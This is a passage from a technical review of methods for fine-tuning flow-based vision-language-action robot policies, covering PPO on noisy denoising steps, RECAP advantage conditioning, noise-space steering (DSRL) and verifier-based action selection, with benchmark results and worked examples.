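Papers still differ on how to divide credit between the two loops. *Fine-tuning Diffusion Policies with Backpropagation Through Diffusion Timesteps* (2025) argues that the longer decision process can waste training data, and instead treats the sampled noise as part of the state. *DIA* (2026) keeps the denoising steps as the main decisions and focuses on the advantages of intermediate steps.

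### πRL on simulated benchmarks

Chen and colleagues started with SFT versions of π0 and π0.5, froze the vision-language model, and trained only the 300-million-parameter action head with PPO. The table gives success rates in percent. For CALVIN, success means completing five instructions in a row.

| Model and benchmark | SFT | Flow-SDE | Flow-Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, LIBERO | 57.6 | 96.1 | 97.6 |
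| π0.5, LIBERO | 77.1 | 97.9 | 98.3 |
| π0, ManiSkill | 38.4 | 78.8 | 77.8 |
| π0.5, ManiSkill | 40.1 | 90.9 | 89.7 |
| π0, MetaWorld | 50.8 | 78.1 | 85.8 |
| π0.5, MetaWorld | 43.8 | 70.7 | 66.1 |
| π0, CALVIN | 57.5 | 61.7 | 59.9 |
| π0.5, CALVIN | 61.3 | 87.0 | 84.5 |

Both variants improved both models on every benchmark, and neither variant was consistently better. Fixed and learned noise also had similar success rates in a separate comparison on LIBERO-Long, so the learned noise network doesn't seem essential.

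The LIBERO gains are so large partly because the starting models were fine-tuned on few demonstrations. The π0.5 model used only 40 of the full dataset's 1,692. SFT on the full dataset reaches 96.9% without any reinforcement learning, 1.4 points below the best result in the table. So on LIBERO, reinforcement learning mostly made up for missing demonstrations, which could still be valuable where simulation is cheaper than collecting demonstrations.

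With the same step densities, PPO brought π0.5 to 97.9% on LIBERO, compared with 91.5% for GRPO, and the gap was about as large for π0. Flow-SDE also raised GR00T N1.5 from 52.5% to 89.9%. For that model, Chen and colleagues had to remove dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, because it made the probability ratios unstable.

Some of the improvement carried over to new conditions. On ManiSkill tests with unfamiliar visuals, objects, instructions or starting positions, π0.5's success rate rose from 26.4% to 49.3% with Flow-SDE and 53.4% with Flow-Noise. In a CALVIN scene the model had not trained in, success rose from 61.3% to 79.1%. When Chen and colleagues trained on 45 MetaWorld tasks and tested on five others, success fluctuated without a clear gain. Robots trained this way seem to get better at familiar kinds of tasks more than they learn new ones.

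The evidence from real robots is thin. Chen and colleagues built a realistic simulation of one pick-and-place setup, trained a policy there and ran it on the physical arm. That policy succeeded 40% of the time, while the SFT policy never completed the task. Chen and colleagues don't report the number of attempts.

### How much noise and how many steps

Chen and colleagues varied the noise level and the number of denoising steps in Flow-SDE for π0 on LIBERO-Spatial. The next table shows success rates in percent before reinforcement learning and after 100 training rounds. They used four denoising steps when varying the noise level, and a noise level of 0.5 when varying the number of steps.

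| Setting | SFT, deterministic | SFT, with noise | After training, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise level 0.2 | 65.2 | 62.3 | 59.5 |
| Noise level 0.5 | 65.2 | 56.0 | 93.5 |
| Noise level 0.8 | 65.2 | 46.6 | 95.3 |
| 1 denoising step | 63.8 | 9.4 | 73.8 |
| 2 denoising steps | 64.9 | 28.3 | 90.8 |
| 4 denoising steps | 65.2 | 56.1 | 93.5 |
| 8 denoising steps | 63.2 | 62.6 | 84.3 |

The lowest noise level reduced performance the least at first but led to the worst policy. PPO clipped many more updates at this level, which is consistent with the ratio being more sensitive when the noise is small. The highest level lowered performance by almost 19 points at the start but gave the best final result. Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern for images. A noise level of 0.1 slowed learning, 0.7 worked well, raising it to 1.0 brought no further gain, and still more noise made training fail.

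More denoising steps make the noisy sampler more accurate but training harder. Eight steps nearly removed the initial drop in success rate, yet the trained policy did worse than with two or four. Longer action chunks had a similar trade-off. Executing 20 actions per chunk instead of five raised the SFT model's deterministic success from 65.2% to 72.6%, but lowered the trained policy's success with the noisy sampler from 93.5% to 87.5%.

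### Smaller gains from better starting points

In results from 2026, the gains depended on the task and the starting policy. Yin and colleagues used noisy denoising steps to train GR00T N1.5 and π0.5, which both started with a 90.6% success rate on LIBERO-Long. A baseline rewarded only for completing the whole task gained 0.6 percentage points with GR00T N1.5 and 2.0 with π0.5. On long kitchen tasks, where SFT left far more room for improvement, it gained only 1.6 and 1.8 points. On the longest of these tasks, GR00T N1.5 fell from 27.9% to 25.1%.

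A tractable ratio therefore isn't enough when the robot rarely succeeds. Rewarding completed subtasks, as Yin and colleagues did, helped much more on the same kitchen tasks.

Other new work changes parts of the training procedure. *Outcome-Balanced PPO and Policy-Induced Flow Rectification for Flow-Based VLA Policies* (2026) keeps the Gaussian steps and gives each one its own PPO ratio. *Uncertainty-Gated Exploration Noise Suppresses Task Collapse in Online RL Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses the policy's uncertainty to control the exploration noise, with the aim of preventing a flow VLA from collapsing on some tasks during training.

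### Simulator time and a different sampler at deployment

These methods need many attempts. For LIBERO, Chen and colleagues list settings of 500 training rounds with 512 attempts each, or 256,000 attempts per suite. One round on the Long suite allows up to 245,760 robot actions, which would take one real robot about 3.4 hours at 20 actions per second, not counting the time to reset the scene. Yin and colleagues collected 51,200 simulated attempts at the kitchen tasks, which took 32 A100 GPUs about 48 hours. Chen and colleagues say they train in simulation because of this low efficiency.

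Each attempt also needs a reward. A simulator can check automatically whether the bowl is on the plate, but with a real robot, a person or another model has to judge the result.

The policy usually trains with noise and runs without it. Before training, the gap in success rate between these two conditions can be large, as the step tests show. Training can narrow or widen the gap, depending on the noise level. At a level of 0.8, the gap for π0 fell from 18.6 points to 2.8, and the trained policy succeeded in 98.1% of attempts without noise. At 0.2, the gap grew from 2.9 points to 13.6. For image generators, *Understanding Sampler Stochasticity in Training Diffusion Models for RLHF* (2025) proves a bound on the difference in reward between the two samplers, and finds that more noise during training can improve images generated without noise.

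The policy that performs best with noise may not perform best without it. A robot trained with shaky movements might learn to stay farther from obstacles than it needs to when the noise is removed. Chen and colleagues sometimes saw the success rate rise steadily with noise but oscillate when the policy ran deterministically, and found that more denoising steps could help.

### Human preferences instead of task success

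The VLA experiments above used automatic rewards for success or partial progress, not human preferences. The closest robot work using human preferences is *FDPP* (2025), which applies classic RLHF to a diffusion policy instead of a VLA. It learns a reward function from people's preferences, then fine-tunes the policy with reinforcement learning, adding a KL penalty so that the policy keeps its original skills.

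Image generators provide more direct evidence that noisy flow steps work with a preference reward. Liu and colleagues trained one with PickScore, a reward model fitted to a large set of human choices between images. Its average score on test prompts rose from 21.72 to 23.31 with a KL penalty and to 23.41 without one. But without the penalty, different starting noise produced nearly identical images.

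This penalty is easy to compute for Gaussian steps because the divergence between two normal distributions has a simple formula. But it applies to the whole denoising path, so it can penalize changes in how the head produces movements even when the distribution of finished movements stays the same. In the two-step example, that distribution is unchanged but the penalty is 1.0. The penalty still limits changes in behaviour, because the divergence between paths is never smaller than the divergence between finished actions.

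Applying the same method to a VLA would mean replacing the simulator's success check with a reward model. People couldn't judge 256,000 attempts, so the reward model would have to score most of them, including movements unlike any that people had compared.

Developers could also skip the reward model. In *Using Human Feedback to Fine-tune Diffusion Models without Any Reward Model* (2023), people choose between two generated images, and a DPO loss raises the probabilities of the denoising steps that produced the preferred image and lowers those of the steps that produced the rejected one. A robot policy could learn this way from pairs of its own action chunks if developers saved the denoising steps for both chunks. Human corrections, such as those in FlowPRO, have no denoising steps, so developers would first have to construct them.

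## Methods that need no action likelihood

PPO and DPO compare an action's probability under two models, which is difficult with a flow head. Developers can avoid this comparison by giving the policy an extra input that describes how good an action is, learning which starting noise to feed the policy, or sampling several action chunks and executing the best one.

### Labelling each action as better or worse

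*π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto et al., 2025) describes a VLA that learns from its own attempts through advantage conditioning. The training method, RECAP, repeats three steps: the robot attempts a task, a value function learns to estimate the robot's progress, and the policy trains on all the attempts with a label attached to each action.

The value function is a separate, smaller vision-language model. From the camera images and the instruction, it predicts how many more steps the robot needs to finish. Each step costs a reward of −1 and failure brings a large penalty, so a person only has to record whether each attempt succeeded. The advantage of an action then compares two predictions made 50 steps apart:

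$$A(o_t, a_t) = \sum_{t'=t}^{t+49} r_{t'} + V(o_{t+50}) - V(o_t).$$

Suppose the value function predicts 3,000 remaining steps when the robot reaches for a sleeve. If it predicts 2,900 after 50 more steps, the advantage is −50 − 2,900 + 3,000 = 50, because the robot is 50 steps ahead of the earlier prediction. If the shirt slips instead and the prediction rises to 3,100 after those 50 steps, the advantage is −150.

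The software compares the advantage with a threshold and adds "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" to the policy's text input. During fine-tuning, Amin and colleagues usually set the threshold so that about 40% of the data from the robot's attempts counted as positive. They lowered this share to 10% for folding T-shirts and shorts, where the demonstrations had produced a reliable but slow policy. An action labeled negative can therefore be either ordinary or a mistake.

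The policy learns by imitation from all the data, including the mistakes. When it controls the robot, the software always supplies the positive label.

The earlier cup example, where careful grasps succeed 80% of the time and hasty ones 50%, shows why this helps. If the robot uses each grasp half the time and every successful lift gets a positive label, 100 attempts produce 40 careful positives and 25 hasty ones. When given the positive label, the policy then grasps carefully about 62% of the time instead of 50%. It still grasps hastily the rest of the time because hasty grasps that succeed by luck are also labeled positive.

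### Why the method needs no ratio

The model in *π\*0.6* has two action outputs, a string of FAST tokens $d$ and a continuous chunk $a$ from a flow head. Neither output is an input to the other, so their log-likelihoods add. In the notation used earlier for flow heads, with $I$ for the label, the bound is

$$\log \pi_\theta(a, d \mid I, o) \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau, z}\Big[\log p_\theta(d \mid I, o) - \alpha_\tau \big\| v_\theta(a_\tau, \tau, I, o) - (a - z) \big\|^2\Big] + c.$$

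The first term is the exact log-probability of the tokens. The second is the flow training loss, weighted by $\alpha_\tau$ at each flow time, and $c$ doesn't depend on the model. Amin and colleagues offer the bound only as rough motivation, because the link between flow loss and likelihood depends on assumptions.

A rough bound causes less trouble in RECAP than in DPO or FPO because RECAP only lowers the flow error on recorded actions, while DPO and FPO also raise it on bad ones. RECAP imitates bad actions too, but under the negative label.

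The formula for the improved policy does contain a ratio:

$$\hat\pi(a \mid o) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid o) \left(\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid I, o)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid o)}\right)^{\beta}.$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the mixture of people and earlier policies that produced the data, $I$ is the positive label, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the label counts. With $\beta = 1$, the reference probability cancels and leaves $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid I, o)$. The network learns this distribution by imitating labelled data, so training does not require computing the ratio.

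A larger $\beta$ doesn't require densities either. During training, the software omits the label 30% of the time, so the same network can also act without one. At run time, the flow head can then move further in the direction that the positive label adds:

$$v = v_{\text{no label}} + \beta\,(v_{\text{positive}} - v_{\text{no label}}).$$

If the two velocities are 1.2 and 1.6, $\beta = 2$ gives 2.0. In the cup example, the formula with $\beta = 2$ would raise the share of careful grasps to 72%. Amin and colleagues found that high values of $\beta$ push movements towards the edge of what the policy has learned and can make them too aggressive. They rely mainly on the threshold and set $\beta$ between 1.5 and 2.5 where that helps.

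### Laundry, espresso and cardboard boxes

Amin and colleagues tested RECAP on a two-armed robot. The table compares the final policies with versions fine-tuned only on demonstrations. Throughput is the number of successful completions per hour, so it reflects both speed and reliability.

| Task | Time limit | Autonomous attempts | Attempts with corrections | Throughput |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold a T-shirt or shorts | 200 s | 300 in each of two rounds | none | up about 50% |
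| Fold varied laundry | 500 s | 450 | 287 | more than doubled |
| Make a double espresso | 200 s | 414 | 429 | more than doubled |
| Assemble a box | 600 s | 600 in each of two rounds | 360 in each of two rounds | about doubled |

The failure rate on varied laundry and espresso fell by about half. Success exceeded 90% on every task except varied laundry, which the researchers measured on button-up shirts, one of the hardest items. The espresso robot ran for 13 hours straight. These tasks are longer and more realistic than most in this literature, and training took hundreds of attempts per task, compared with hundreds of thousands for PPO in simulation.

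When a person takes over during an attempt, RECAP labels all the person's actions as positive. This assumes that experts always correct well, so the policy learns to imitate even slow or clumsy corrections. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that taking over disrupts the task and that corrections rarely improve subtle qualities such as speed. They use corrections mainly to fix large mistakes. The value function labels the robot's own actions before the takeover, which could locate a mistake better than APO's rule of rejecting the last ten actions.

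Human corrections also make it harder to tell how much the labels contribute. The T-shirt result is the clearest evidence of their effect, because that training added no corrections. For the other tasks, no comparison policy imitates the same new data without labels. FlowPRO's comparison is also inconclusive, because its version of advantage conditioning had no learned value function.

In a separate test, the robot had to fold a shirt with the collar facing up, starting from a position where the earlier policy often failed. After two training rounds of 600 attempts each, it succeeded 97% of the time. According to the main text, this training used no interventions, but the appendix lists 658 episodes with corrections, so the result may not come from reinforcement learning alone.

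Amin and colleagues also trained two alternatives on the T-shirt data collected for RECAP. Advantage-weighted regression, which imitates better actions more strongly, reached reasonable success, but the resulting policy worked much more slowly. A version of PPO with a surrogate likelihood was stable only with very small updates, and its throughput was also far below RECAP's. PPO works best on fresh attempts from the current policy, so this comparison shows that it uses stored data poorly but doesn't show how it would perform against RECAP with unlimited new attempts.

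Researchers have since changed how the policy receives its evaluation. *ALIGN* (2026) describes χ0, which predicts from pairs how much progress an action makes within a task stage, then turns the prediction into a binary label. *GigaBrain-0.5M* (2026) conditions the policy on a world model's predictions of value and future states.

### Training tokens and a flow head together

The two outputs in *π\*0.6* come from a training method called knowledge insulation. *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (Driess, Springenberg et al., 2025) trains the vision-language backbone to predict FAST tokens while a flow head learns to generate the same action chunks in continuous form. The backbone learns what matters for control by predicting the tokens. On the robot, only the faster flow head generates movements.

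The flow head receives the backbone's internal features through attention, the operation by which one part of a transformer uses information from another. During training, a stop-gradient lets these features reach the flow head but prevents the flow loss from changing the backbone. An attention mask also stops the FAST tokens and the continuous actions from attending to each other. Without the mask, the model could copy one output from the other instead of predicting it from the images.

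The stop-gradient protects the backbone from a flow head that starts with random weights. In a test where the robot had to put requested household items in a drawer, models without the stop-gradient followed instructions less well and succeeded less often. However, when Driess and colleagues also trained on general image and text data, models without it could follow instructions well too. Freezing the backbone produced 0% success, because its original features lacked information that the robot needed.

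The token loss also speeds up training. On a table-clearing task, π0, trained with the flow loss alone, needed 7.5 times as many training steps to reach similar performance. Training both outputs takes only about 20% more compute per step. Tokens from simple binning also helped, but less than FAST tokens.

*LabVLA* (2026) uses the same approach for laboratory robots and reports that flow gradients made the backbone's features less reliable. *Vision-Language Models Are Joint Denoisers in Robotic Action Generation* instead lets flow gradients reach the backbone, which also takes part in every denoising step. Its model, JADE, had an average success rate 20.8 points higher than π0.5's on four real two-armed tasks. JADE starts from π0.5's trained flow head, and its new connections have no effect until training strengthens them. This may avoid the disruption that a randomly initialized flow head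 causes, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

### A preference update that leaves the motion unchanged

In a model with both outputs, DPO can be applied to the tokens because they have exact probabilities. But if the flow head drives the robot, lowering the probability of a rejected token string may not change how the robot moves. None of these papers tests such an update, so this argument is inferred from the design.

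Suppose the model's token output and flow head both give a rejected movement a probability of 0.30. If DPO updates only the last layer of the token output, it can lower the token probability to 0.01 while the flow head still produces the movement 30% of the time. Training would appear to have worked, judging by the token log-ratio, but the robot would behave exactly as before because it executes the flow head's movements.

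If DPO also updates the backbone, the movements can change, because the flow head takes the backbone's features as input. The stop-gradient doesn't prevent this. As *FineART* (2026) points out, it blocks only the flow loss's gradient, so the backbone still receives the full gradient from the token losses. However, the DPO loss doesn't ensure that the flow head uses the changed features correctly. The rejected movement might become rarer, stay as common or be replaced by a worse one.

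Developers could train the head to follow the new features by adding the flow loss on preferred chunks, but the head would learn from the rejected chunks only indirectly. RECAP avoids the mismatch because it trains both outputs with the same label. Xia and colleagues' tests of APO on the FAST version of π0 also avoid it, since the tokens themselves control that robot.

### Learning which noise to start from

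For a given observation, the usual flow sampler turns each starting noise into one fixed action chunk. *Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning* (Wagenmaker, Nakamoto and colleagues, 2025) uses this to improve a policy without changing its weights. Its method, DSRL, trains a small network to choose the noise instead of drawing it at random.

In the earlier one-dimensional example, the flow turns noise $z$ into the movement $0.5 + 0.1z$. If movements near 0.6 succeed more often, the small network learns to choose noise near 1. During this training, the noise is treated as the action and the frozen flow policy as part of the environment. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm can therefore train the network without the density of the final movement, gradients through the denoising steps, or access to the VLA's weights.

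One version of DSRL also uses the fact that different noises can produce nearly the same action. It trains one network to rate robot actions and a second to predict the rating of the action that each noise would produce. The second network can rate noises the robot has never tried, and the method can learn from actions recorded without their noise. On a simulated assembly task, training without this addition needed about twice as many samples.

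On a real robot, DSRL raised π0's success at switching on a toaster from 5 of 20 attempts to 18 of 20, after 80 training attempts. Success at putting a spoon on a plate rose from 15 of 20 to 19 of 20 after 65 training attempts. Luck could explain the spoon improvement but is unlikely to explain the toaster one. Each steering network learned a single task, so these training counts aren't directly comparable with the number of attempts needed to train one policy on a whole benchmark.

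DSRL can select only movements that the frozen policy can already produce. In the example, a movement of 1.0 would require a noise value of 5, which is so rare in training that a real network's response to it would be unpredictable. Wagenmaker and colleagues warn that a policy trained on narrow data may offer too few movements to choose from, and they cannot tell in advance how far a policy can improve. In their tests on one simulated task, even policies trained on poor demonstrations could be steered, though the robot learned more slowly at first.

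Large action chunks also make the noise harder to choose. For π0, the noise contains 1,600 numbers, 32 for each of 50 actions. *You've Got a Golden Ticket* (2026) reports that DSRL fails when it has to choose all of a VLA's noise directly, so DSRL repeats one smaller noise vector across the chunk. The noise then no longer varies over time as it did when the flow head was trained. The paper instead searches for a single noise vector that works well for every observation, which requires no extra network but can't adapt to the scene.

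*OGPO* (2026) describes a variant in which the small network proposes several noise samples and a value function picks one. Zang and colleagues support DSRL for π0-type models only as a preliminary extension, and they consider stable training of VLAs on older data an open problem.

These papers use rewards, but DSRL could in principle learn from preferences. If the small network outputs a normal distribution over noises, DPO could compare two noises for the same observation using exact densities. Several noises could still encode the same movement, though, and human corrections would come without any noise to score.

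### Sampling several actions and choosing one

A policy that often fails may still produce a good action if sampled several times. *RoboMonkey* (Kwok, Agia and colleagues, 2025) therefore trains a separate 7-billion-parameter model, called a verifier, to choose among candidate actions.

The verifier learns from 20 million synthetic comparisons. For each state in a set of demonstrations, the software samples several actions from a policy and prefers those closer to the demonstrated one. This produces many comparisons from the same state without moving a robot. The labels also account for motion error, which token probabilities don't. But they aren't based on whether an action would work, so an equally good route around an obstacle is rejected if the demonstrator took the other one.

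For a preferred action $a_w$ and a rejected action $a_l$, the loss adds a penalty to the Bradley-Terry model:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\Big(R(a_w) - R(a_l) - \alpha\,(\Delta^* - \hat\Delta)^2\Big).$$

Here $R$ is the verifier's score, $\Delta^*$ is the difference between the two actions' motion errors, and $\hat\Delta$ is the size of the gap between their scores. Without the penalty, a larger gap would always reduce the loss, but with it the loss for a single pair is lowest when the gap equals $\Delta^* + 1/(2\alpha)$.

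While the robot runs, OpenVLA proposes a few actions. The software fits a normal distribution to their movements, sets the gripper by majority vote, and draws 16 candidate actions. The robot executes the highest-scoring one. On four real tasks with unfamiliar objects or instructions, this raised the success rate from 35% to 60% (14 to 24 of 40 attempts). On LIBERO-Long, it rose from 49.8% to 56.5% over 500 attempts. Both gains are a little over two standard errors, so they are probably real, but their size is uncertain.

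TokenPB, the method by Zhao and colleagues described earlier, needs no separate verifier because it uses the VLA's own token probabilities to choose among the flow head's chunks. A preference update to the token output could therefore change which chunk the robot executes, even though the flow head generates the chunks.

An ablation on LIBERO measures the benefits of training and selection separately. With only one chunk generated, the policy reached 91.9% without the token loss and 93.2% with it. (The paper's main results give 93.9% for the second policy.) Choosing among 16 chunks by token probability raised this to 96.8%. Choosing among 16 at random gave no improvement, so extra samples help only when there is a useful score for choosing among them.

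TokenPB also raised success rates on new real-world instructions and object arrangements, by an average of 16.4 points across three models. On LIBERO, with the same π0.5 policy, TokenPB reached 98.4% and a reproduction of RoboMonkey's verifier reached 97.3%, a gap too small to favour either method.

The token score measures how typical a chunk is of the demonstrations, so it uses no information from failures and favours the most common movement. Suppose 70% of demonstrations pass an obstacle on the left and 30% on the right, and that the score ranks every left-hand chunk above every right-hand one. Among 16 samples drawn in those proportions, at least one will almost certainly go left, so the robot will nearly always go left, even if passing on the right is safer. Zhao and colleagues reply that the score depends on the current scene, so it can favour a detour where people usually made one,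 but this helps only if the demonstrations include such scenes.

### What each route gives up

DPO explicitly trains the policy away from a rejected action, whereas advantage conditioning depends on the policy using its label. If those few words did not affect its output, the policy would imitate mistakes along with good actions. This risk is plausible, since Driess and colleagues found that even their improved models sometimes failed to follow instructions when the images alone predicted the demonstrated action.

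DSRL steers away from noises that lead to failure, but the frozen policy can still produce every bad movement it could before. Choosing among samples also leaves the policy unchanged, so it works only if a good action appears among the candidates. If each sample has a 10% chance of being good, 16 independent samples include at least one good action 81% of the time. If the chance is 1%, they include one only 15% of the time, and in the remaining cases even a perfect verifier has no good action to choose.

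Selection also adds the most delay. RoboMonkey takes about 650 ms to sample and check 16 candidates, in which time a robot running at 50 actions per second would carry out 32 actions. Kwok and colleagues concede that this may be too slow for fast control. TokenPB adds less than 200 ms even with 64 candidates, because it processes the images and instruction once and reuses the result for every chunk. DSRL adds only the time to run a small network. Advantage conditioning adds almost no delay with $\beta = 1$, but a larger $\beta$ requires the flow head to predict two velocities at each step.

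All of these methods except TokenPB and the fixed noise vector rely on a learned model of which actions are good. In RECAP, an error in the value function mislabels some training examples, but correct labels on similar examples can outweigh it. A verifier's error affects the robot immediately. Picking the highest score also favours overrated actions. If 16 candidates are equally good and their scores contain independent, normally distributed errors, the winner's score is too high by an average of 1.8 standard deviations of the error. A poor evaluator can make a policy worse. When Kwok and colleagues paired OpenVLA with V-GPS, an earlier method that ranks actions with a learned value function, the combination did worse than OpenVLA alone on their simulated tasks.
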